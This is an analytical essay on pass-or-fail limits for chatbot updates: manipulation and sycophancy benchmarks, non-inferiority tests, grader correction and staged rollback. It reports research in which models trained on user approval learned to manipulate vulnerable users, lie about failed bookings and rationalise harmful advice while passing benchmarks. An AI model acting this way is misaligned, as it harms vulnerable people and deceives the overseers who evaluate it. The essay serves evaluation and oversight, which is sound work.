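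Google DeepMind's alert threshold is not yet a limit outsiders could check, because neither the framework nor the model card gives a number for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company may raise it, provided the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the more serious level. A medical device maker would generally need another review to make a similar change.

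The framework also covers people who misuse a model to manipulate others on a large scale, which is a different danger from the one that most chatbot updates raise. It requires a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model. Later versions need one only if they are meaningfully more capable in ways that could undermine the earlier safety case. An update that only changed a chatbot's personality, as OpenAI's mostly did in April 2025, might not need one. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also treats harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

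### Counting tactics without human participants

A company can measure propensity much faster, because it needs only the chatbot's replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "dark patterns" from web design, where it means features that steer people against their own intentions, such as a hidden unsubscribe button. The paper tested 14 models, all now old, with 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of behavior. Three language models graded the replies.

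On average, the models showed the targeted behavior in 48% of cases. The most common behavior, at 79%, was "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text the user asked the model to rephrase. "User retention" came next at 77%, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Sycophancy was the least common, at 13%.

The 77% is the share of those conversations in which the grader found an attempt to foster a sense of friendship, which the users in the prompts ask for. It doesn't show that the models manipulated people that often. In one prompt, someone who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to asks for encouraging words. A kind reply might count as user retention even if it doesn't mislead the user or bypass their reasoning. Another of the six categories, harmful content, covers requests such as an essay in favor of starvation diets, where the model may be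 doing what the user asked. A limit on DarkBench's average score would therefore restrict several other things as well as manipulation.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a study by De Freitas and colleagues, examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had a language model chat with six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After an app's fourth reply, the model sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers saved the app's next reply. They collected 200 of these replies from each app. Two people then sorted the replies into six manipulative tactics. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user to answer a question, and some carried on as though the user hadn't said goodbye.

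This test is better suited to a limit because the user has said what they want. Raters only have to decide whether the reply tries to stop the user from leaving, not what the user ought to believe or how friendly a chatbot may be. A company could run the test on every update within hours. The test would also need some conversations where the chatbot should try to keep the user talking, such as when the user has just mentioned suicide.

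Newer benchmarks use longer or more complex conversations. Akbulut and colleagues list DeceptionBench, which examines models' written reasoning for signs of deception; OpenDeception, which simulates both sides of a conversation; and PersuSafety, which tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. They argue that no benchmark can measure successful manipulation without a real person whose mind might change.

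Simulated users can also distort measurements of propensity. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with language models, the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic rose from 8.8% to 22.3% for the AI with a hidden goal, and from 30.3% to 64.5% for the AI told to manipulate. They attribute the increase to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. For a company testing its ordinary chatbot, the more relevant figure is 1.9%, the rate when the AI was told only to help the simulated person decide.

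### How training on approval can target a few users

A low average rate of manipulation can mislead if the model manipulates only certain people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that training can produce such a model without anyone intending it. The paper came out about five months before OpenAI's April 2025 update.

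They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The team trained the model to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up and less of what earned a thumbs-down, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the process several times. The conversations took place in four settings:

- In therapy-like chats, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging it.
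- In travel booking, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who did it had a good experience at first and then rated the model higher.
- In political chats, users rewarded agreement with their views.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The model encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and left out the dangers of risky choices. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behavior.

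At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. The team then changed the therapy setting so that only a few did, while the rest preferred sound advice. Those few had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the model could learn to use other clues.

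On existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. The benchmarks probably failed to detect the harmful behavior because their questions didn't contain the clues that triggered it.

The team tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so a company that relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem. The team also had a language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about bookings to another kind of manipulation, trying to talk users out of their trips, for instance by mentioning the weather in New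 York.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When the team let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, that reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

These experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. The users were language models, and the team admits that the advice setting was unrealistic. Real users also don't come with a paragraph describing their character, although a chatbot's memory can contain something similar. In a study that Williams and colleagues cite, Wen and colleagues found a related but less extreme effect with real people. Models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the raters about factual and programming questions.

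Later experience with deployed chatbots supports only part of the concern. The documented problem with both OpenAI's April 2025 update and Meta's thumbs-up models was flattery, not the targeting of vulnerable users.

To detect whether a chatbot targets vulnerable users, a company could send each test message twice, changing only what the chatbot knows about the user. One profile might describe an independent person, and the other a lonely person who trusts the chatbot completely. The limit would apply to the difference in the rate of harmful replies between the two profiles. If 2% of users were vulnerable and a model harmed all of them but no one else, about 2% of conversations in a typical sample would contain a harmful reply. In the paired test, the rate would be 100% for the vulnerable profiles and zero for the others.

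This works only if the testers include the right clues. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the model's replies to the kinds of conversations it was trained on. Only the company has those conversations, so an outside tester would need its cooperation.

### Who decides what is manipulative

Any count of tactics depends on somebody's judgment. Akbulut and colleagues chose their eight tactics after consulting university experts, and had other people and a language model apply the definitions. The automated grader matched expert labels on 95% of clear examples. It matched ordinary people's labels on only 57% of harder cases, which the researchers drew from replies that an earlier version of the grader had flagged.

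On a small sample of the hard cases, the experts didn't agree with the ordinary raters either. Their agreement was −0.046, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts agreed somewhat more with the grader (0.15), which Akbulut and colleagues see as a sign that the grader applies a more stable standard. They may be right, but 0.15 is close to chance, and the grader's scores might reflect the same assumptions as the experts' ratings.

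Kran and colleagues found better agreement, though it varied by category. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

Kappa between the human labels and the three automated graders ranged from 0.62 to 0.72 for user retention and from 0.27 to 0.73 for sycophancy. The grader with a kappa of 0.27 agreed with the human labels on 89% of replies, but sycophancy was so rare in this benchmark that two raters who both nearly always answered "no" would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance.

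Better instructions would probably settle some of these disagreements, but others concern facts or values. Under the definition Akbulut and colleagues use, an appeal to fear must exaggerate or invent a danger, so a rater has to know how great the danger is. On a disputed policy, people on opposite sides will often differ over what counts as exaggeration, so the verdict can depend on who the raters are.

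A company could avoid much of this dispute by starting with tactics that leave a factual record. In the booking experiment, the software logs whether the booking went through, so anyone can check whether the chatbot lied about it. False claims that an offer ends tonight or that the chatbot is human are also checkable. Replies to a goodbye require more judgment, but the user has at least said they want to leave. Appeals to guilt and social pressure are harder to judge, so for those, as for social sycophancy, a company could require only that an update do no worse than the previous version.

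### What a limit could cover

A limit on tactics is the practical choice for routine updates because the company can test compliance before every release, on the finished product with memory switched on, and report the results for each tactic separately. The company should also check that the chatbot still gives strong warnings when they are justified, such as telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance.

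Human trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every update. Suppose a company wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 46% to 49% in the share of people who switch sides, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 4,300 people per version who started on the other side. Fewer than half of participants did in the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, so the company would have to recruit roughly 10,000 people per version to study one topic.

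The health experiments showed that results from one subject may not apply to another either. Participants in India also changed their views or took action at significantly different rates from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. Those comparisons combined people who had talked to the AI with people who had only read the cards, so they don't show how much the AI added in each country. Even so, the differences make it risky to test in one country and release worldwide.

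A smaller trial, recruiting about 900 people per version, could still detect a rise as large as 10 points. The company could run such a trial for major new models and whenever an update gave the chatbot something to sell or promote. These trials could also reveal influence that a count of tactics would miss. In the finance experiments, people who talked to an AI that had a hidden goal but was ordered not to deceive them were far more likely to switch sides than those who read the cards.

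## Turning a measurement into a pass-or-fail limit

Suppose a company uses the capitulation rate as its measure and allows an update to raise it by up to two percentage points. It tests each version on 2,000 prompts. The old version gives in on 10% of them and the new one on 10.5%. The update should fail even though the measured increase is only half a point, because a test of this size can't rule out a true increase of more than two points. To avoid arguing over that verdict, the company has to settle several details before anyone sees a result.

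### What to record before the test

Any detail that the company leaves open, it can later settle in the update's favor. A complete record might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of conversations in which the chatbot gives up a correct answer after an objection without a reason |
| Prompts | Sequestered conversations with three different scripts for the objection, one reply to each |
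| Product | The version users will get, with its system prompt and memory |
| Grader | A named model version with fixed instructions, checked against human labels on replies from both versions |
| Comparators | The last released version and the original, both run again alongside the update |
| Margin | Two percentage points against each |
| Sample size | 5,000 prompts per version |
| Subgroups | Users who ask for reassurance and users in distress, each with a full sample |
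| Analysis | Upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase |
| If the update fails | The old version stays, and a repaired update needs new prompts |

The last row follows the procedure in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026). Developers may search for a good candidate however they like on development data, but then they freeze it and test it on separate data. If it fails, the old version stays in use. Repairing the candidate and retesting it on the same prompts would let developers fit it to the test.

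A limit also needs rules for tests that nobody runs and replies that nobody can label, both of which are easy to forget. The release rules for a small self-training model in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) treat an unmeasured check as a failure, so developers can't get around a test by skipping it. When Huang and colleagues checked their automated grader on 500 replies to requests for advice, 7.2% of the cases were unclear. That is more than three times a two-point margin, so the way unclear replies are counted could decide the result. The strictest rule counts them as failures for the new version but not for the old one.

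### Which version to compare with

As with medical devices, a limit can compare an update with the last version and with the original, and it can also set a fixed ceiling. Suppose the capitulation rate starts at 10% and each update adds two points, the most that the margin allows. Ignoring measurement error, the three kinds of limit would judge the versions as follows:

| Version | Rate | At most 2 points above the last version | At most 2 points above the original | At most 15% |
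|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1 | 12% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Update 2 | 14% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Update 3 | 16% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Update 4 | 18% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Update 5 | 20% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Under the first limit alone, the rate doubles in five updates, and OpenAI released that many major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Creep regularly occurred under simple approval rules that didn't control errors across the series of updates. The rules that performed better test a candidate against earlier approved versions. They also set a budget for the risk of a wrong approval, and each test uses up part of it.

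Feng and colleagues also define an acceptable update as one that is worse by no more than the margin on any measure and better on at least one. This would stop a company from making changes that improve nothing, but sycophancy could still rise gradually because nearly every chatbot update is better at something, such as mathematics.

Measurement error slows the decline because a company has to show that the increase is below the margin. With 5,000 prompts per version, an update that raises the true rate from 10% to 11.5% would pass about 12% of the time. With 50,000, it would pass about 72% of the time. A company that runs very large tests can therefore use nearly the whole margin with every update, so the comparison with the original becomes more important.

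*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that some methods for controlling errors over a series of updates work only if the distribution of the data stays the same. People's use of chatbots changes, so a score the original earned two years ago may not be comparable with a new one. To compare an update with the original, the company would therefore have to keep the original working and run it on the current prompts. Stored replies would be enough for single questions, provided the current grader labels them again, but not for conversations with a simulated user.

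A fixed ceiling doesn't require testing the old model, and it can fail an update even if the old model was just as bad. But it depends on measuring the absolute rate accurately, so grader errors affect it the most. It also lets a good chatbot get much worse in one update. Under a 15% ceiling, for example, its rate could rise from 3% to 14%. A limit that combines all three comparisons covers the weaknesses of each.

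### The non-inferiority rule

The usual rule comes from drug trials. In the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), a new drug passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its disadvantage lies below the margin. For a chatbot, let $\hat p_{\text{old}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{new}}$ be the measured rates, $n$ the number of prompts per version, and $M$ the margin. The update passes if

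$$\hat p_{\text{new}} - \hat p_{\text{old}} + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{\text{old}}(1-\hat p_{\text{old}}) + \hat p_{\text{new}}(1-\hat p_{\text{new}})}{n}} < M.$$

The square root is the standard error, which is how much the measured difference would typically vary between tests. With rates of 10% and 10.5% and 2,000 prompts per version, the standard error is 0.96 points. The upper limit is therefore 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.96, or about 2.4 points, and the update fails. With the same rates but 5,000 prompts per version, the standard error would be 0.61 points and the upper limit about 1.7, so the update would pass.

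Under this rule, an update whose true increase equals the margin has about a 2.5% chance of passing. A failure means the company hasn't shown that the increase is below the margin, though it may still be. The company can't keep adding prompts until the result improves unless it planned in advance to check the data several times and adjusted the rule to account for those checks.

People often use a weaker rule without noticing, and release an update because the test found no significant harm. This is risky, as *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how chatbots adapt to a user's state, shows. Human raters found serious safety failures in 6 of 72 replies from models given one set of instructions and in 1 of 72 from the unmodified models. The difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, so the paper makes no claim in either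 direction. A company that treated this result as proof of safety would be accepting a possible 15-point increase in serious failures.

In one simulation by Zhang, Wu and Qian, an update had 32 subgroups with 512 test cases each, and its score in one subgroup fell slightly further than the margin allowed. The update passed the rule that checks for significant harm in 99.7% of trials, but passed the non-inferiority rule in only 2.6%. Using fewer test cases makes the significant-harm rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority rule harder, so only the non-inferiority rule gives a company a reason to test thoroughly.

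The FDA stresses a weakness of the non-inferiority rule, which is that careless work tends to make two treatments look alike. Carelessness usually causes a trial to fail if the trial is meant to show that a drug is better, but it can cause a non-inferiority trial to pass. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a set of prompts so easy that no version ever gives in, so both versions would score zero and any update would pass.

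Drug researchers can add a placebo group to check whether a trial could have detected a difference at all. This is often unethical, since some patients would go without an effective treatment. Testing a bad chatbot offline harms nobody, so a company could always include a deliberately sycophantic version. If that version passed, the company would know that the test doesn't work.

### How many prompts a test needs

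A test should be large enough that a sound update will usually pass. The chance of this is called the test's power. The number of prompts per version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + z)^2\,\big[p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}}) + p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})\big]}{\big[M - (p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})\big]^2},$$

where the rates are now the true ones the company expects and $z$ is 1.28 for 90% power. If both true rates are 10% and the margin is two points, the formula gives about 4,700. Other assumptions change the answer considerably:

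| True rate, old version | True rate, new version | Margin | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2 points | 4,700 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 point | 18,900 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 2 points | 8,600 |
| 10% | 9% | 2 points | 2,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 points | 13,100 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts the test needs. A company that expects a real improvement needs far fewer prompts, so a tight limit requires the least testing from companies that have reduced sycophancy.

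Published benchmarks are often too small for this purpose. ELEPHANT's sets of 3,027 advice requests and 3,777 unsupported statements both fall short of the 4,700 needed. FIGS has only 390 scenarios. At a failure rate of about 27%, like GPT-6 Astra's, its upper limit would be roughly six points above the measured difference, so it could detect a serious deterioration but couldn't support a two-point margin.

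These figures assume that each version gets its own prompts. Giving both versions the same prompts usually makes the test more precise, because a hard prompt is hard for both. The number of prompts needed then depends on how often the two versions get different labels. If their true rates are the same and their labels differ on 8% of prompts, a two-point margin needs only about 2,100 prompts. However, the analysis has to use the paired results, and the company can't be sure beforehand how often the labels will differ.

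### Repeated prompts and long conversations

Ten replies to one prompt tell a company less than single replies to ten prompts. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If a test has $N$ replies in total, with $m$ replies to each prompt, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the labels of two replies to the same prompt, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If a test collects ten replies to each of 500 prompts, and replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 replies are worth about 909 independent ones. Suppose the measured rates are 10% for the old version and 10.5% for the new one, and each version was tested on separate prompts. The upper confidence limit on the increase is then about 3.3 percentage points, but treating all 5,000 replies as independent would give 1.7. If the largest allowed increase is between those two figures, an update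 that should fail would appear to pass.

The same applies to replies within a conversation and to prompts that differ only in wording. Huang and colleagues gave the models each situation in eight wordings, so they calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole situations rather than single replies. *The Frontier Must Grow* likewise counts a family of related test items once.

Repeating prompts is still useful for finding which ones cause trouble. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses harmful requests, comparing single replies with the majority of 20 replies to the same prompt. A single reply gave the wrong classification for about 7.5% of prompts, and using three replies reduced that to about 5%. A developer needs those repeats to fix individual failures, but should generally spend its budget on new prompts when estimating an overall rate.

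### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

So far the calculations have taken every label as correct, but the reported rate also depends on the grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). If the true rate is $\theta$, the grader will flag a share $p$ of replies:

$$p = \theta\,\text{Se} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp}).$$

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

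$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}.$$

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed rate of 14% means a true rate of (0.14 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 10.6%. Under a fixed ceiling of 12%, the observed rate would fail, but the corrected rate might pass.

Whether it would pass is uncertain because the company has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have labeled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In the example, a simplified version of the paper's formula shows that labeling 100 sycophantic and 100 acceptable replies would leave an uncertainty of about 4.6 points in either direction, however many prompts the grader scored. Labeling 1,000 acceptable replies instead of 100 would reduce it to 1.6 points.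 When most replies are acceptable, specificity matters most, so most of the labeling should go toward estimating it. Lee and colleagues propose labeling a small batch first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest of the labeling.

With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend films and products, the specificity for one catalog was based on three labeled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

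A grader's overall rate of agreement with people isn't enough to correct its results either. Huang and colleagues report that their grader agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. The disagreements could be mostly sycophantic replies it missed or mostly good replies it flagged, and the two cases would need very different corrections.

If the grader is equally accurate on both versions, the true difference between them is the observed difference divided by Se + Sp − 1. In the test with 5,000 prompts, dividing by 0.85 raises the upper limit from 1.69 points to 1.99. The update would still pass a two-point margin, but with almost no room for uncertainty about the grader's accuracy. With a worse grader, whose sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity is 0.80, a true increase of four points would be measured as 1.6.

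But the grader may not be equally accurate on both versions. Suppose an update raises the true rate from 10% to 12% but makes the flattery subtler, so that the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.70. The observed rate then drops from 13.5% to 12.8%, and the update looks like an improvement.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences of this kind with real models. Two graders marked biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Se + Sp − 1, which is 0 for grading no better than chance and 1 for perfect grading, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's for one grader, and 0.18 and 0.53 for the other. Applying one model's correction to both could yield a confident result in the wrong direction. The graders' accuracy differed much less between the models in mathematics. Two versions of one chatbot are probably more alike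 than Gemma and Qwen, but the company should still have people label replies from both versions for every update.

### When the behavior is rare

Some failures are serious even if they almost never happen, such as encouraging a user to stop taking medication. A grader that works well for common behavior is then nearly useless by itself. The share of its flags that are false is

$$\frac{(1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp})}{\theta\,\text{Se} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp})}.$$

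If the behavior occurs in 1 of 1,000 conversations and the grader is as accurate as before, about 98% of its flags are false. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag roughly 5,100, of which 90 would be real cases. People could read all 5,100, though it would be a lot of work, so a limit on a rare behavior should count only the cases that people have confirmed.

Often the testers find no cases at all. That doesn't mean the rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no case in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

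$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Finding no cases of a behavior in 520 prompts, the size of the safety benchmark AdvBench, rules out rates above about 0.57%, and finding none in 2,100 prompts rules out rates above 0.14%. To show that a behavior occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, a company needs about 3,000 conversations with no cases, or more if its grader might miss some cases.

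Even then, the company wouldn't know whether the update had made things worse. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 trials per model typically turn up no failures, which gives only an upper limit on each version's failure rate. Both rates could be anywhere below 0.15%, so the new version could fail ten times as often as the old one. To rule out an increase from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 with 90% power, a company would need about 21,000 conversations per version.

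Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should change a tester's mind. If an unacceptable version fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000, a test of 520 prompts would be clean 59% of the time for the unacceptable version and 77% of the time for the acceptable one, so a clean result is weak evidence. If the rates were instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result would be about 14 times as likely from the acceptable version as from the unacceptable one.

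Kaur proposes dealing with rare failures by using a test that separates good versions from bad ones more sharply. Suppose a series of provocations draws a harmful reply from 90% of unacceptable versions and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean run would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure, if unacceptable versions fail on 1 in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000. For chatbots, this favors conversations aimed at known dangers, such as those using the paired profiles that could show whether a model targets vulnerable users. But the percentages are hard to know, and a series that provokes every model equally often would not help identify the better version.

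ALE estimates how often a failure occurs by first making it more common. Fine-tuning changes how likely a model is to choose each possible next word. ALE reverses that change, measures the failure rate in the altered model, and uses the result to estimate the rate in the normal model. This requires access to the model itself, which the company has. Because the result depends on that final estimate being right, ALE is for now more suitable for deciding where to look for failures than for deciding whether an update passes.

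### Passing several limits at once

A chatbot needs more than one limit, just as the FDA's patient monitor has one for missed emergencies and another for false alarms. If an update must pass every test, the company doesn't have to make each test stricter as it adds more. A version that breaks one limit can be released only if it wrongly passes the test for that limit, and the chance of that is at most 2.5%, however many other tests there are. In simulations by Zhang, Wu and Qian, the non-inferiority rule wrongly released the harmful update in 2.9% of trials with one subgroup and 2.6% with 32, against a target of 5%.

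Good updates pay the price. If a sound update takes ten independent tests with 90% power each, it passes them all with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35,$$

so the company would wrongly block it about 65% of the time. To bring the overall chance of passing back to 90%, each test would need about 99% power. With true rates of 10% and a two-point margin, that means about 8,300 prompts per version for each test instead of 4,700. The problem is smaller if the tests tend to pass and fail together, as tests of similar behavior often do.

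Zhang, Wu and Qian ran into this problem in experiments on a public dataset of digits. Their procedure kept the old model in every run, even when the new one was more accurate on average, because the tests were too small to show that no subgroup had become worse off. A company in this position would do better to set a few limits, each tested on a large sample, and to treat the remaining measurements as information without a pass mark. Averaging the results, or requiring only nine passes out of ten, would let a chatbot pass despite flattering people in distress, as long as it stayed firm about history dates.

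The company needs to make each test stricter only when passing any one of several tests is enough, for example when it tests many candidate updates and releases whichever one passes.

### Where the margin comes from

The formulas work for any margin, even a poorly chosen one. With a margin of zero, the non-inferiority rule would require the company to prove that every update was better than the last. An update that changed nothing would pass only 2.5% of the time, no matter how large the test. The company therefore has to accept some possible worsening and justify the amount.

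Drug regulators set pass-or-fail limits in two steps, which the FDA illustrates with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials showed that an older drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and by at least 2.1 points allowing for uncertainty. The agency then decided that a new drug should keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit. The death rate with reteplase could therefore be at most 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase, and reteplase met that limit.

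The 2.1 came from evidence, but the choice of half was a judgment. EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, objected to this step in comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, calling the choice subjective and "probably in many cases not well-understood". The FDA kept it with good reason, because a drug that did only slightly better than nothing would be a poor replacement for one that saves lives.

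A company could copy the method by deciding how much of an earlier improvement an update may lose. On OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, keeping half of the standard GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o would allow the score to nearly double, from 0.052 to about 0.099. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns about this danger, since a large benefit doesn't make a large loss acceptable. The draft is also more relevant to chatbots because it covers comparisons of safety, which the FDA's guidance doesn't, and asks for a margin based on an acceptable increase in risk.

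The most convincing justification for a margin would start from evidence of harm to people. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users in April 2025 asked about a personal quarrel each week, and an update made the chatbot wrongly take the user's side in two more of every 100 such conversations. That would affect 100,000 people a week. If sycophantic replies reduced apologies and admissions of fault by 25 percentage points in real life, as they did in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the update would prevent about 25,000 of them a week. Each step is uncertain, especially the assumption that a two-point rise on a test means a two-point rise in ordinary use. Still, the people choosing a margin could use this estimate as a concrete basis for debate.

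A limit could be set at the rate at which people endorse the user's action, which was 39% for the advice requests that Cheng and colleagues studied. That limit would have blocked almost every model, so it could serve as a long-term goal but not yet as a condition for release. The human rate is also an imperfect standard, because people flatter one another, and those who answer strangers online may be harsher than a good adviser would be. Human performance is even less useful as a limit for factual questions, because a chatbot need not abandon correct answers as often as a person does.

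The best current chatbot's score is a sensible basis for a fixed ceiling on how often a chatbot gives in, provided the same test shows that this chatbot also accepts valid corrections. If one company's chatbot gives in on 4% of questions, another company can hardly argue that 10% is unavoidable. The record should give the number and the date so that the ceiling doesn't move whenever a competitor releases a new model. But the best chatbot may still do harm, and a competitor's score doesn't show how much worse an update can acceptably make a chatbot.

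When the evidence doesn't settle where the limit should be, people have to negotiate it. The European Medicines Agency recommends consulting experts and patient representatives, and strongly discourages changing the margin after the results are in. It also rejects the impracticality of a larger trial as a reason to choose an "arbitrary achievable margin". Chatbot companies have less excuse than drug companies for choosing such a margin, at least in automated tests, because running a few thousand more prompts is cheap compared with recruiting a few thousand more patients.

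The two agencies differ on whether other benefits can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a wider margin if the new drug has been shown to have an important advantage. The European draft doesn't allow one for advantages the developer expects, and would weigh those advantages separately once the trial has demonstrated them. The European approach seems safer for chatbots, because companies promise that almost every update will be more capable and could use that promise to loosen the limit every time.

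The negotiators also have to decide whether to state the margin in percentage points or as a ratio to the old rate. A two-point rise increases a 10% rate by one-fifth but triples a 1% rate. For a common behavior, such as giving in on a factual question, a margin in points is easy to understand and test. For rare and serious behavior, the margin should be a ratio, such as no more than 1.5 times the old rate, even though showing that an update meets it may take tens of thousands of conversations.

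## Deciding on a release and checking live use afterwards

A company should finish testing an update offline against its limits before trying it on real users, because a failed test is harder to act on once users have shown that they like the new version. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update despite its testers' doubts, after the update had done well in an A/B test.

### The order of decisions

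The shares and durations in this table are only examples:

| Stage | Who has the update | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Nobody | The model, system prompt, memory settings and graders no longer change |
| Offline limits | Nobody | The update passes every limit on sequestered prompts |
| First exposure | 1% of users, for two weeks | Live rates stay within their margins |
| Widening | 10%, then 50%, for a week each | Live rates stay within their margins, including in small groups of users |
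| Full release | Everyone except 1% | None: monitoring continues, and the company can still roll back |

If developers change anything after the freeze, even one line of the system prompt, they have a new candidate and must start again.

The 1% who keep the old version provide a fair comparison. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of misbehavior in ChatGPT for OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that the rate of the typical type of misbehavior varied more while one version was in use than it did between that version and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, but a company that compared this month with last month could still easily mistake a change in its traffic for an effect of the update.

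The first stage has to include enough people to reveal the harm. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal intent in a given week. A first stage covering 1% of a billion weekly users would include ten million people, about 15,000 of whom would express suicidal intent that week. If the old version replied badly in 1% of those conversations, the company would need about 10,400 conversations per version to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%. OpenAI could collect that many in a week. A chatbot with a million weekly users would have only about 15 such people in a 1% first stage, so a small company can learn little about rare harms from a staged release and has to rely on its offline limits.

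### When to roll back

The company should widen a release only if the live rates pass the non-inferiority rule. Failing that rule can't be the trigger for a rollback, because every update would fail on the first day, when there is too little data. The company could instead stop widening while the evidence is unclear, and roll back once the evidence shows that a live rate has risen by more than the margin.

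For rare and severe failures, the trigger can be a number of confirmed cases. Suppose the old version produces an average of two a week in a group of a certain size, and the company gives the update to an equally large group. The number of cases will vary by chance. If they occur independently, two possible triggers would work as follows:

| Roll back after | False alarms if the update is no worse | Chance of detection each week if the rate has tripled |
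|---|---|---|
| 5 cases in a week | 1 week in 19 | 71% |
| 7 cases in a week | 1 week in 220 | 39% |

The lower trigger seems better for detecting encouragement of suicide, since a missed problem could lead to deaths, while a false alarm would cause the company some inconvenience.

The company should commit to the trigger publicly, because withdrawing a popular version is unpleasant. When OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6 in November 2026, some users called it painful and said the replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Under that kind of pressure, a company that hadn't already committed would be tempted to wait for more data.

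### The ChatGPT update of August 2026

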